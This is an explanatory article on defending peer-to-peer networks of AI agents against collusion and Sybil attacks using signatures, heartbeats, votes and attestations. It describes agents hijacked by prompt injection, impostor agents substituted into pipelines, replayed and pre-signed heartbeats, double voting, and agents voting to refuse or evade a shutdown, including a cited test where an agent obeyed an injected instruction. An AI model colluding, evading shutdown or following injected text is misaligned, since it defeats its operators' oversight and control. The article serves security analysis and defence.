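# Collusion and Sybil attacks in peer-to-peer networks of AI agents, and what cryptographic attestation can do about them

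## What a peer-to-peer network of AI agents is, and who might attack it

A peer-to-peer network of AI agents is a group of agents that exchange messages and reach decisions directly, without one server that all of them must trust. An AI agent here means a large language model inside a program that runs it in a loop. The model plans a step, and the program carries it out with its tools and feeds the result back to the model as input for the next step. Every agent has an operator, the person or organisation that runs it and is responsible for it.

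Agents in a peer-to-peer network rely on short messages to learn which peers are still running, what the group wants to do and whom to trust. Anyone who can distort those messages can steer the group. Several agents may collude, coordinating to get an outcome that the network's rules are not meant to allow or that the agents' operators do not intend. Or a single party may mount a Sybil attack, in which it poses as many independent members. Digital signatures and security chips protect against some of these attacks, but how much they help depends a good deal on who is attacking.

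### Peers and orchestrators

Software that combines several agents usually has a coordinator. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which four agents produce a financial report. An orchestrator, Agent A, sends Agent B to find market news and company filings, has Agent C extract revenue and net income from the filings, passes the figures to Agent D for trend analysis, and writes up the result. If one company runs all four, it can read every log and switch off any agent that misbehaves, without a vote. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls this singular governance. It distinguishes this from federated governance, where several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, and from open environments, which have no central governing authority. The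 further a system is from having a single owner, the more of the available controls are beyond the power of any one organisation to apply.

Peer-to-peer networks belong at the federated and open end. *Agentic Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026) compares them with file-sharing networks such as BitTorrent. In file sharing, a downloader can verify a piece of a file by checking it against its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content. Agents are harder to check because they rely on each other's claims about what they can do, such as publishing content with a credentialed tool, and a hash can't verify those claims.

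Some of these networks are already running. Pilot Protocol gives each agent a virtual address and encrypted connections, and two agents can talk only after both have agreed to trust each other. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (2026) analyzes the trust links among 626 agents on it. Olas registers its agents on a blockchain, and each "agent" is really a small network of several operators who each run one or more copies of the same program. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more ambitious system, in which an agent on someone's personal device broadcasts a digest of a task, agents elsewhere judge whether the task suits them, and those that respond negotiate terms directly. Zhang and colleagues support the design with simulations and a prototype of one component, but they have not built the whole system.

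These networks still have some central parts. A registry relays the first handshake between two Pilot Protocol agents, and Olas depends on its blockchain. "Peer-to-peer" describes how the members communicate and decide, and an assessment of any design has to consider which central parts remain and what happens if they fail.

### Heartbeats, votes and attestations

Three sorts of message carry most of the weight in what follows.

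A heartbeat is a short message that an agent sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. *NirvanAI Behavioral Trust Protocol (NBTP)* (Pelto, 2026) proposes a protocol in which each agent broadcasts a heartbeat at least every 120 seconds, and its peers mark it as suspect if they hear none for 300 seconds.

A vote is one agent's signed statement for or against a proposed group decision. *AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2026) describes a scheme in which agents vote on whether to reject an anomalous order they receive from their supervising authority, such as an order to shut down a hospital.

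A peer attestation is a signed statement by one agent about another. Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *NostrAgent*, have agents vouch for particular capabilities of their peers, so that a newcomer choosing between two weather-data agents has something besides the agents' descriptions of themselves. (Remote attestation, despite the name, is a different thing: a signed report from a machine's hardware about which software the machine has loaded.)

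All three depend on digital signatures. An agent first generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it shares with everyone. It signs a message by using the private key to compute a signature from it, which in NostrAgent is 64 bytes long. Anyone can then use the public key to check the signature against the message, and the check fails if even one character of the message has been changed. Working out the private key from the public key is infeasible, so peers can check an agent's signatures without being able to forge them.

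A valid signature therefore means that something with access to the private key signed exactly this text. It does not show whether the text is true, or who or what had access to the key. It also does not show that the signature is fresh, since yesterday's heartbeat still verifies today. A common remedy for this is a nonce, a random number used only once. In the direct version of the *InterSAGE* (2026) handshake, two agents each sign a nonce and check the other's signature, while the private keys stay inside an isolated part of each machine.

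### Open and gated networks

A public key identifies a member only if the network has some rule about which keys count. In an open network, anyone may join by creating a key. Larsen and Moghaddam make it a design principle that an agent's key pair can be created without contacting any outside service, and that no registration authority can refuse it. But an ordinary laptop can produce thousands of key pairs in seconds, so the number of keys doesn't show how many parties are behind them. Larsen and Moghaddam try to counter this through payments, which put a minimum price on each identity.

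A gated network accepts only keys that an issuer or the existing members have enrolled. Under Aylward's strict proposal, the operator applies to a regional authority with a description of the intended use and a risk assessment. The agent goes through capability tests, a check of its core software and adversarial testing in a sandbox. The authority then issues a certificate that binds the agent's name to its public key. For agents of medium risk and above, the private key must be generated and stay inside protected hardware, either a trusted execution environment (TEE), which is a part of a processor that isolates running code from the rest of the machine, or a hardware security module, which is a separate device for holding keys. When a high-risk agent replaces its key, more than 75% of its peers must sign the new one before the authority accepts it.

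Olas is somewhere in between. An operator must lock up a deposit for each copy it runs, and loses that deposit if the other copies prove misbehaviour. This excludes operators who can't pay, but one who can afford a single deposit may be able to afford ten.

### Twenty agents and a 75% vote

The example throughout is a small network of 20 agents, each with its own signing key. The network acts on a proposal when more than 75% of its members vote yes. All 20 vote, and 75% of 20 is 15, so a proposal needs a quorum of at least 16 yes votes.

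The threshold comes from Aylward, who gives "greater than 75%" as an example of a suitable supermajority both for rejecting an order and for approving a new key. If the vote to reject succeeds, the agents ignore the order, perform only pre-approved safe operations and alert a board of human reviewers. Aylward does not specify a group size, and 20 was chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

AIGA is an Internet-Draft, a working document in the public repository of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. According to the IETF's *Internet-Drafts* page, anyone can write such a draft, the opinions in it are the author's alone, and it has no formal status. The record of Aylward's draft lists it as an individual submission of 26 January 2026, with no IETF stream and an expiry date of 30 July 2026. No working group had adopted it. An earlier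 version with the same title (Aylward, 2025) has expired. Pelto's protocol is also an individual draft, and the "Standards Track" label at its head is the status its author hopes it will get.

So a draft like this is good evidence of what its designer proposed and the reasons they gave, but it isn't evidence that anyone has built the system or that it would withstand an attack. AIGA is useful here because it combines heartbeats, votes, peer attestations and hardware-held keys in one design and makes definite claims about them that we can test by argument. *Pilot Protocol* (2026) is also an Internet-Draft, but the evidence that agents use the system comes from observing the network rather than from the draft.

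### Who might attack

A threat model is a statement of which attackers a design should withstand, what those attackers can do, and what the designer assumes. In their threat model, Wang and colleagues assume that hostile peers may create Sybil identities, exaggerate their abilities, inject malicious instructions, steal data and collude to manipulate reputation scores. They also assume that nobody can break standard cryptography, or forge signed evidence without first compromising a key or a TEE.

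Without such a statement, "secure" has no definite meaning, because a defence can be judged only against a particular attacker. For example, a chip that never releases its private key is an excellent defence against someone who wants to copy the key and use it elsewhere, but it does nothing to stop someone who can persuade the agent to sign a false statement with that chip. Six attackers are worth naming in the 20-agent network.

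**An outsider on the network path** has no member's key but controls some of the connections between members, or a relay that forwards their messages. This attacker can delay, drop and replay messages, and can read any that the members do not encrypt, but cannot forge them. In NostrAgent, for example, relays can store and forward signed messages but cannot produce them. Dropping messages may still do enough harm. Under Pelto's timing rule, an outsider can get an honest agent marked as suspect by blocking its heartbeats for five minutes.

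**A thief with one key** has copied a member's private key and can sign as that member from any machine. In a vote that counts each key once, the thief controls one vote in 20, and can sign attestations in the victim's name. If the victim votes too, the peers may see two contradictory statements signed with the same key, and they cannot tell from the signatures which is genuine. Aylward accepts that a thief could impersonate an agent until the authority revokes the key, and proposes replacing keys regularly, perhaps every 30 days, to limit how long a stolen one is useful.

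**A hijacked member** still has its key on its own machine, but somebody else now influences what it signs. The usual route is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a web page or document that the agent will read, and the model follows it as an instruction. Pelto points out that an agent with valid credentials can still behave maliciously, and adds two other causes, tampering with the model's training and swapping in another model. Like the thief, the hijacker gets one vote in 20. But there is no copied key to look for, and the hijacker would also influence what the agent signs with a replacement key.

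**A coalition of members** is a group of agents that belong to different operators and work together against the rest. Each signs with its own key, so every signature is valid. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, 2025) argues that securing agents one at a time cannot deal with this, because agents may coordinate over hidden channels and each agent's actions may look harmless on their own. Aylward lists "peer collusion" among the threats to AIGA and offers signed messages as the remedy. This remedy is weak because a signature prevents outsiders from forging a colluder's vote but doesn't stop the colluder from casting one.

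**An operator running many agents** may do so openly. Olas' *Threat model* allows an operator several copies and assumes that typically no more than a third of all copies are malicious, but its assumptions don't limit how many one operator may own. If the operator hides that it controls them all, the extra agents are Sybil identities. Aylward says a Sybil attack on AIGA is impossible unless the attacker steals a supermajority of the hardware-protected keys. This would be right if one party could never enrol repeatedly under different names, which depends on what the issuer checks at enrolment.

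**A corrupt issuer or hardware maker** could abuse the trust that members place in it. An issuer can certify keys for agents that do not exist, or revoke the certificates of honest ones, without stealing anything. Aylward allows for an authority that someone has hacked or legally compelled, and intends the 75% vote, by which members can reject its orders, as the last defence against it. But the authority also decides who the members are, and therefore who can vote. Publishing every certificate in a public log, as AIGA requires, would help others notice surplus members, though possibly only after those members had voted. Whoever controls a hardware maker's root keys could vouch for software that a machine is not running, and a faulty chip could leak the keys it holds. For its highest-risk agents, AIGA requires two different TEEs, so that an attacker would have to defeat both at once. Other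 designs assume that this kind of attacker does not exist. Olas, for example, assumes that the owner who sets up an agent, and can shut it down, is honest.

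## What signed heartbeats, votes and attestations prove

### Agents known only by their position

Many multi-agent programs use no signatures. The orchestrator sends a subtask to a slot in the workflow, such as "researcher", and treats whatever comes back from that slot as the researcher's work. If a call fails and the orchestrator retries it, a different process may answer, and the orchestrator can't detect the change.

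In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) looked for this weakness in 147 recorded runs (traces) from the TRAIL benchmark, in which people had labelled 836 errors. They kept an error only if an attacker could provoke it, it recurred at the same point in several traces, and it corrupted work beyond where it began. In 77 traces (52.4%), they found the conditions for what they call silent agent substitution, in which an impostor answers in an agent's place and the rest of the system accepts it. In 45 traces, agents repeated failed tool calls without checking that the retry reached the same endpoint.

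These figures count opportunities for attack, since nobody had attacked the runs. They also combine two different kinds of task. The weakness appeared in 83.9% of the traces from SWE-Bench, a set of software repairs that a single agent did alone, and in 44.0% of those from GAIA, a set of general research questions on which one agent directed another. An agent working alone can't be swapped for another agent in the system, so the SWE-Bench cases presumably concern the tools it called, and the GAIA figure is the better guide to systems with several agents.

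Bappy and colleagues tested impersonation by building a pipeline of ten agents and replacing some of them with hostile ones. The attack succeeded in 76% to 78% of runs, depending on the model (GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Kimi K2.5), meaning that later agents accepted the planted content and passed it on. It damaged the final answers less than their other attacks did, because reviewing agents filtered out some of the content. They recommend checking every responder against a lasting credential, and a signing key can serve as one.

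### A heartbeat from creation to acceptance

Pelto's heartbeat contains the protocol version, the message type, the agent's public key (which is also its name), a network identifier, the time in milliseconds, a sequence number and the signature. Suppose agent 7 in the 20-agent network is about to send heartbeat number 4,812.

Agent 7 first has to put the message into canonical form. The message is in JSON, a text format for labelled data, and programs can write the same JSON content with the fields in a different order or with extra spaces. Either difference would change the signed text and make the signature check fail. Pelto therefore requires the JSON Canonicalization Scheme, a standard that prescribes one way of writing any given content. Agent 7 then signs the canonical text with Ed25519, a widely used signature algorithm, and broadcasts the result.

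A peer that receives the message rebuilds the canonical text and checks the signature against agent 7's public key. It then compares the sequence number with the last one it accepted from agent 7. If that was 4,811, the new heartbeat passes. A recording of heartbeat 4,811 fails, although its signature is still valid. Each peer has to store only one number per sender, but the protection depends on both sides keeping their records. A peer that has just joined has no earlier number to compare with, and if agent 7 crashes and restarts its count from zero, its peers will refuse its genuine heartbeats.

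A nonce is stronger where two agents can talk back and forth. In the handshake of Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* (2025), a draft specification for networks of agents, one agent sends another a nonce, a random number that expires after 30 seconds. The other agent signs that number together with a random number of its own and its identifier, and returns the signature. The first agent checks, among other things, that the challenge has not expired, that a registry lists the responder as active, and that the signature matches the key in the registry. The reply can also include the responder's capabilities and a trust score it gives itself, but the signature covers neither, and Microsoft has the verifier take both from the registry instead.

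Replay matters more when the message is an instruction. If an attacker resends a valid request to pay an invoice, an honest agent might pay it twice. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) deals with this by having each agent record the task number and step number of every message it accepts. The agent refuses any message whose pair of numbers it has already recorded, so it executes each step at most once.

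### What silence means

Pelto treats an agent as a suspect after 300 seconds of silence, with no grace period. If an agent sends a heartbeat every 120 seconds, the longest interval allowed, losing two in a row is enough to make it a suspect. On a connection that loses one message in ten at random, the chance of losing any given pair of consecutive heartbeats is 1 in 100. At 720 heartbeats a day, a peer at the other end would wrongly suspect the agent about six times a day.

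The rule is tolerable because agents can recover quickly. An agent suspected only of missing heartbeats may regain its trusted status as soon as a peer receives a valid heartbeat with a higher sequence number. An agent can also announce planned maintenance in a signed notice, which suspends the check for up to an hour.

Pelto treats silence in several contexts at once as a worse sign. If an agent goes quiet in two or more contexts, such as a chat service and a payment system, within 300 seconds, a peer multiplies the agent's trust score by 0.6. Once peers have confirmed this wider silence, the protocol also lets them quarantine a suspect agent, which must then go through admission again. Since both time limits are 300 seconds, an honest agent that loses its internet connection for five minutes may meet both conditions together, and the quick recovery would then not help it. A peer cannot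 tell from silence alone whether the agent has crashed, its network has failed or an attacker is blocking its messages.

Regular heartbeats don't prove good conduct either. Pelto acknowledges that a compromised agent can keep sending them after it stops doing its real work. A heartbeat proves only that something holding the key is running, and only if nobody signed the heartbeat in advance. The message contains nothing that the receivers chose, so an agent could sign a day's worth with future timestamps and leave a simple script to send them on schedule.

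### Credentials that expire when a parent goes silent

*Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (HBHC; Deochake, 2026) uses heartbeats to withdraw access as well as to raise suspicion. It is designed for an agent that starts child agents to help it, each of which needs a credential to use services such as a code repository or a database. Under OAuth 2.0, a common standard for giving programs access, that credential may be a token that lasts an hour. If the operator shuts down the parent agent because it has gone wrong, its children can keep using their tokens until they expire. Deochake calls these children zombie agents.

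Under HBHC, a child needs its own key and a recent heartbeat from its parent:

1. The parent divides time into numbered intervals. In each one it signs a hash of its heartbeat public key and the interval number, and sends the signature to its children.
2. When a child wants to use a service, the service sends it a random challenge. The child signs the challenge together with the interval number and the parent's signature.
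3. The service checks that the interval is recent, that the parent's signature is valid, that the child's credential belongs to that parent, and that the child's own signature is valid.

The service needs only its own clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key. It doesn't have to contact a central server, so revocation works even if the network between the two is down. Nobody has to get an order to stop to the children or rely on their cooperation.

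Deochake proves a limit on how long a child can keep its access:

W_z ≤ W_max + Δh + ε

Here W_z is the longest time for which a child can still authenticate after its parent's shutdown, W_max is the maximum age of an acceptable heartbeat, Δh is the interval between heartbeats, and ε is the largest difference between the parent's clock and the service's clock. Suppose W_max = 30 seconds, Δh = 10 seconds and ε = 1 second, and the operator shuts the parent down just after it signs a heartbeat at 12:00:00. The service accepts that heartbeat during the interval in which the parent signed it and the next three, so until 12:00:40 on the service's clock. If that clock is one second behind the parent's, the child can authenticate until 12:00:41, which is 30 + 10 + 1 = 41 seconds after the shutdown. If the operator had shut the parent down at 12:00:09 instead, the child would have had about 32 seconds.

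The proof rests on several assumptions. The parent's heartbeat key must stay secret, because a thief could use it to produce heartbeats indefinitely. Deochake relies on protected hardware for this. The service must have stored the parent's public key before any network failure, and the clocks must stay closely synchronized. In Deochake's tests, a service whose clock lagged by 30 seconds went on accepting children for 70 seconds. Above all, someone has to notice that the parent is misbehaving and shut it down, because the 41 seconds start only after the shutdown.

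In Deochake's measurements with 10-second intervals, children lost access after 39.2 seconds, against a theoretical limit of 40 with synchronised clocks. The claim that HBHC shortens exposure 90 times compared with OAuth 2.0 comes from dividing 3,600 seconds, the worst case for a one-hour token, by 40. Against the five-minute certificates that Deochake also considers, the same calculation gives a factor of 7.5. Producing a heartbeat, building a child's proof and checking it took only 0.26 milliseconds in total on an Apple M2.

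A test with real language models was more informative than the timings. Five agents running GPT-4o-mini were calling tools when Deochake killed their orchestrator. With OAuth tokens, they made 175 more calls in the next 44.7 seconds and could have continued for most of an hour. With HBHC, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. In another test, an agent received an injected instruction to ignore authentication errors and keep going. It obeyed, but all ten of its attempts failed because it had no fresh heartbeat to present.

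Honest children also lose access when heartbeats fail to arrive. In a simulation, losing 10% of heartbeats caused only 0.15% of legitimate requests to fail, but a 40-second outage would lock out every child. Deochake suggests that parents could sign some heartbeats in advance and hand them out as a reserve. This reduces false denials, but a child can keep using its reserve after the parent has stopped, so the 41-second limit no longer holds as stated.

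In the 20-agent network, HBHC would suit the helpers that each member starts, but it is a poor fit for the members themselves because a peer has no parent whose silence should end its membership.

### Votes, and how to prove that an agent cast two

A signed vote needs enough context that nobody can reuse it elsewhere. If agent 7 signed only the word "yes", anyone could attach its signature to any proposal. A vote therefore includes a hash of the proposal's exact text, the round number, the choice and the voter's public key, and the voter signs all of it. A peer checks that the key belongs to a member, that the signature is valid and that the hash matches its own copy of the proposal, then counts that key once. The round number prevents replay, so a yes from round 3 can't be counted again in round 4.

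Nothing so far stops agent 7 from equivocating, which means sending conflicting signed statements to different peers. In round 3, it could send a yes to ten peers and a no to the other nine, and each recipient would see one valid vote. But any peer that obtains both votes has a compact proof of misconduct, consisting of two validly signed messages with the same key, proposal and round but opposite choices. Anyone who knows agent 7's public key can check this proof without trusting whoever sent it. Agent 7 can't plausibly claim that one of the votes was forged unless someone else got hold of its key.

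Blockchains have used this kind of evidence for years. The networks in the Cosmos family agree on each new block by voting, and Cosmos' *Data structures* defines duplicate-vote evidence as two votes by one member, in the same round and at the same height (position in the chain), for different blocks. A node that sees two such votes circulates them so that the network can punish the member who cast them.

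An honest agent can equivocate by accident, for example if its operator restores it from a backup that predates its vote and it votes again in the same round. CometBFT, the voting software that these blockchains use, guards against this by having the signer record the height, round and type of the last message it signed. The signer then signs a new proposal only for a greater height or, at the same height, a later round. An agent network could adopt the same rule if each agent saves its record where a restart cannot erase it.

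Equivocation is detected only if someone compares the two conflicting statements. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* offers a proof that agents in its design cannot repudiate conflicting messages they have signed. An auditor collects message histories from all the agents to find such conflicts. The design guarantees detection but not prevention, which can be a serious limitation in a vote. If the network acts on a result within seconds and the peers compare messages an hour later, they will learn who cheated only after the action has happened.

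In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026), agents sign a hash of the answer they have agreed on, and enough signatures form a certificate that anyone can verify. Each identity counts once in a certificate, and an honest agent signs only one hash per round. A dishonest agent can sign two and so help to complete two rival certificates, so the quorum has to be large enough to allow for double signing.

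### Attestations and who stands behind them

Pelto assigns attestation to scanners, measuring services that must be independent of the agents they assess. The steps would be much the same if a peer did the attesting. The agent submits a sample of text, the scanner replies with a nonce, and the agent signs the nonce and returns it. The scanner must reject a nonce more than two seconds old, so the agent can't prepare its answer in advance. The scanner then scores the text from 0 to 1 on three measures, one of which is "hallucination density", and signs a message containing the scores, the agent's key, the time, the nonce and the context. The agent adds its own signature to the whole message and broadcasts it. Peers check both signatures, the timestamp and whether they have seen the nonce before.

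The scanner's signature proves only that someone with the scanner's key signed three numbers. According to Pelto, it proves that a deterministic scan took place, but a dishonest scanner could make the numbers up. Even an honest scanner measures only the text that the agent chose to submit, and a misbehaving agent would naturally submit its best work. Pelto does require scanners to publish their methods and compare results on common test inputs, which should expose a scanner that gives odd scores on those inputs.

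The scanner's signature also has a gap, because the fields Pelto lists for it don't include the network identifier. An agent could therefore take a good result from one network, change the identifier without invalidating the scanner's signature, add a fresh signature of its own and present the result to another network that recognises the same scanner, at least until the timestamp goes stale.

Microsoft's specification includes a registry where agents endorse one another's capabilities, integrity or compliance with rules. Each entry names the endorser, the subject, the claim and the date, but Microsoft plans to add signatures only in a later version. Anyone who could write to the registry could therefore enter an endorsement in someone else's name. Microsoft advises users to treat the entries as information, not proof.

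### Records that both parties sign

When agents from two companies do business, each company usually keeps its own log, and each can alter it. If a delivery goes wrong, neither log settles the dispute. Mih (2026), in *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions*, another individual Internet-Draft, proposes a record that both sides sign in four moves. Suppose agent 3 asks agent 7, which belongs to another company, to ship 200 machine parts:

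1. Agent 3 signs a request that contains a hash of the terms, the name of the company that is to perform it, a nonce, a timestamp and a period of validity.
2. Agent 7 verifies which company is asking and checks the request against fixed rules, such as a limit on the size of an order.
3. Agent 7 signs a reply that refers to the request by its hash, gives the result for every rule, and states the outcome, for example that it carried out the order, refused it or passed it to a human. It may sign only one such reply per request.
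4. Each side signs an acknowledgment that it has received the other's statement.

Afterwards, agent 3's company cannot claim to have ordered 20 parts, because those terms would produce a different hash. Agent 7's company cannot deny having accepted the order. A refusal is recorded just as well as a delivery. Acknowledging a statement does not mean agreeing with it, and a party that disputes the outcome has to say so in another record.

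Either side can also stop partway through the exchange. Agent 7 might ship the parts and never sign the reply, or agent 3 might ignore a refusal. Mih suggests that the party left waiting should register its signed half in a public log, with a note that the other side timed out. This entry shows that it made the attempt, but is weaker evidence than a complete record. Mih has also not yet fixed the byte format of the messages, so two implementations could write the same terms differently and get different hashes, which canonical form is meant to prevent.

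Even a complete record shows only what the two parties chose to sign. "Executed" is agent 7's own account of what it did, and the parts may still be in the warehouse. Two colluding companies could sign a flawless record of a sale that never took place.

### What each message proves

The table assumes that every message has passed all the checks for its type.

| Message | What it proves | What it does not prove |
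|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | Something that can use the agent's key is running, unless it signed the message in advance | That the agent is behaving, or doing any work |
| Child's proof under HBHC | The child's key answered this challenge, and the parent's key signed a heartbeat for a recent interval | That the parent or child is behaving, or that nobody has copied the child's key |
| Vote | This key signed this choice on this proposal in this round | That the voter judged the proposal honestly, or sent every peer the same choice |
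| Two conflicting votes | This key equivocated | Whether the operator, a thief or a faulty backup was responsible |
| Peer attestation | This key signed this statement about this agent | That the statement is true, or that its author is independent of the agent |
| Record signed by both parties | One party requested the action and the other reported this outcome | That the outcome really happened, or that the parties are independent of each other |

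## How many dishonest agents a vote can withstand

A dishonest member's signed vote is as valid as anyone else's, so the only protection against dishonest members is having enough honest ones. The number needed depends on the purpose of the vote, because getting all the honest agents to the same decision is easier than getting them to the right one.

### Three generals and one traitor

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes the problem of reaching the same decision using generals camped around an enemy city, who can communicate only by messenger and some of whom may be traitors. One general, the commander, sends an order to the others, his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. A traitor may do anything, including telling different generals different things. Computer scientists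 call such arbitrary behavior by a participant a Byzantine fault.

Suppose there are three generals and nobody signs messages. Lieutenant 1 receives the order "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". There are two possible explanations:

- The commander is loyal and told both lieutenants to attack, and Lieutenant 2 is lying. Lieutenant 1 must then attack.
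- The commander is a traitor who told Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 is telling the truth.

Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases, so he has to attack in both. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat whenever the commander tells him to, whatever Lieutenant 1 reports. But if the commander is the traitor, he can order Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and both loyal lieutenants will follow their conflicting orders.

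Adding a fourth general solves the problem. Each of the three lieutenants tells the other two what the commander said, then follows the majority of the three versions he has. If one lieutenant lies, each of the other two still has two true versions out of three. If the commander is the liar, the lieutenants are all loyal, so they have the same three versions and make the same choice.

In general, n participants without signatures can withstand f Byzantine faults only if n ≥ 3f + 1. If 3f generals could withstand f traitors, then three generals could withstand one, because each of the three could simulate f of the 3f. Since three generals can't withstand one traitor, 3f generals can't withstand f. The 20-agent network can therefore withstand at most six traitors, since six require 19 agents and seven require 22.

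### What signatures change

Three generals can cope with a traitor if nobody can forge their signatures. The commander signs his orders, and each lieutenant passes on what he received with the signature attached. If the commander signed "attack" for one and "retreat" for the other, both lieutenants soon hold both orders and know that he is a traitor. They then follow a default that they agreed on in advance, such as retreating. A lying lieutenant can't invent an order from a loyal commander. Lamport and colleagues prove that an extended version of this method works for any number of traitors, although tolerating more traitors takes more rounds of messages, with seven rounds needed for six traitors.

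This result assumes that every message between loyal generals arrives, and that a general can tell when a message is missing. In a computer network, that requires a known limit on delays and closely synchronised clocks. Many practical protocols don't rely on such a limit, so they need n ≥ 3f + 1 even with signatures. One is Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (PBFT), on which many blockchain designs build. Up to f members may never answer, so an agent must act after hearing from n − f of them. Any two groups of that size share at least n − 2f members, and n − 2f must be greater than f to guarantee that they share an honest one. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-SecPBFT*, point out that the bound counts keys, so it fails if one attacker holds many of them.

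Signatures also can't make a false statement true. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that if a faulty device, such as a radar, supplies meaningless data, their method can only ensure that every computer uses the same meaningless data. Suppose the 20 agents decide by simple majority whether a supplier has delivered goods, and 11 colluders sign a false yes. Every honest agent receives the same 20 valid votes, counts them correctly and reaches the same wrong answer. However good the signatures are, a vote meant to establish a fact needs an honest majority, and the honest agents must also be right often enough.

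### Quorums in a network of 20

A proposal in the 20-agent network needs yes votes from more than 75% of the agents, which means at least 16, so 16 colluders can pass anything on their own. Five can block anything, because the other 15 agents are only 75% of the network. Fewer than 16 colluders can pass a bad proposal if enough honest agents support it by mistake. For example, six colluders need the votes of 10 of the 14 honest agents.

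Colluders can also equivocate by signing yes votes for two incompatible proposals and sending each vote to different peers. With a quorum of 16 out of 20 members, any two sets of 16 share at least 12 members, so both proposals can pass only if at least 12 members vote for both. The table compares this quorum with others.

| Rule | Yes votes needed (colluders who can pass anything alone) | Colluders who can block anything | Colluders who can get two incompatible proposals passed |
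|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 11 | 10 | 2 |
| More than two-thirds | 14 | 7 | 8 |
| More than 75% | 16 | 5 | 12 |
| All members | 20 | 1 | 20 |

Under the two-thirds rule, six colluders can neither block a decision nor produce two incompatible ones, which matches the limit of f = 6. The 75% rule makes it harder to force a decision through but easier to block one.

These numbers assume that the percentage is of all 20 members. If it were only of votes cast, an attacker who kept eight honest agents offline would leave 12 voters, and 10 colluders among them could pass anything. If it is of all members, a missing vote has the same effect as a no, so an attacker can block a decision by cutting off five honest agents. Aylward requires a supermajority "of peers" and doesn't say whether this includes peers that are offline.

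### A vote to refuse a shutdown

AIGA's peer consensus failsafe lets more than 75% of a fleet vote to reject an order from a compromised authority. Dishonest agents can do serious harm by either forcing or blocking a decision in this vote. AIGA already requires signatures from several regions to shut down a whole fleet, and the failsafe is a further defence in case that check fails. The agents vote only if their internal policy classes an order as anomalous.

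A colluding supermajority could also refuse a legitimate shutdown. In a fleet of 20, sixteen agents would be enough, even if the authority had ordered the shutdown because those agents were misbehaving. Aylward limits the failsafe to the two highest risk tiers, which include agents that control critical infrastructure, so the agents that can refuse a shutdown are also the ones that could do the most damage. An attacker who has taken over the authority and hijacked five of the 20 agents can prevent the fleet from refusing a malicious order.

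The draft is inconsistent about the restricted mode that a fleet must enter after refusing an order. One passage allows pre-approved safe operations, but another allows the agents only to communicate with the authority and wait for instructions. The second rule makes little sense for a fleet that has just decided not to trust that authority.

Aylward relies on the kernel to enforce the restriction. The kernel is a protected program that the agent cannot modify, and it also operates the kill switch. The draft doesn't explain how the kernel gets the result of the vote. If the kernel counts the signed votes itself, a hijacked agent can't misreport the total, though 16 colluders can still outvote the rest. If it relies on the agent's report, a single hijacked agent could escape shutdown by claiming that the fleet had voted to reject the order.

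### Twenty copies of one model

The bound n ≥ 3f + 1 gives the number of faults a network can withstand, but not the probability that more will occur. Designers often estimate that probability by assuming that agents fail independently. Suppose a malicious web page has a 5% chance of hijacking any agent that reads it, and all 20 agents read it. If the agents fail independently, the probability that the page hijacks at least five is about 0.3%, and the probability that it hijacks at least 16 is less than one in 10¹⁷. But if all 20 run the same model with the same instructions, a text that works on one will probably work on the rest. The probability that the page hijacks at least 16 is then close to 5%.

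*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that the classical guarantees do not apply to language-model agents, partly because their behaviour is random and partly because the number of compromised agents can grow as an attack spreads. The first reason is weaker, because Lamport and colleagues allow traitors to behave in any way, so an agent that makes random errors counts as faulty. But the guarantee fails when more than f agents are faulty at once, and a spreading attack makes that much more likely.

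Honest mistakes can be correlated too. A common way to measure the effect is the effective number of voters:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of agents and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two agents, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent votes divides the variance by n, but if the votes are correlated, it divides the variance only by n_eff. For 20 agents with ρ = 0.5, n_eff = 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9, so they reduce the variance about as much as two independent agents would. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) traces the formula to Boland (1989) and Ladha (1992), who studied voting by juries. Adding agents soon stops helping, because n_eff cannot exceed 1/ρ. *Odds Law* (2026) calculates that at a correlation of 0.1,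 a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured ρ for language models that judge which of two answers is better. Ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two styles of prompt each, had ρ = 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but had ρ = 0.56, so together they were worth only 1.41 independent judges. Using models from different companies therefore doesn't ensure independent errors. Adding five small models to six leading ones helped more, raising n_eff from 1.88 to 3.83. But Hossain and colleagues warn that n_eff does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be. A majority vote of the three leading models from different companies was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for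 the mixed group of 11.

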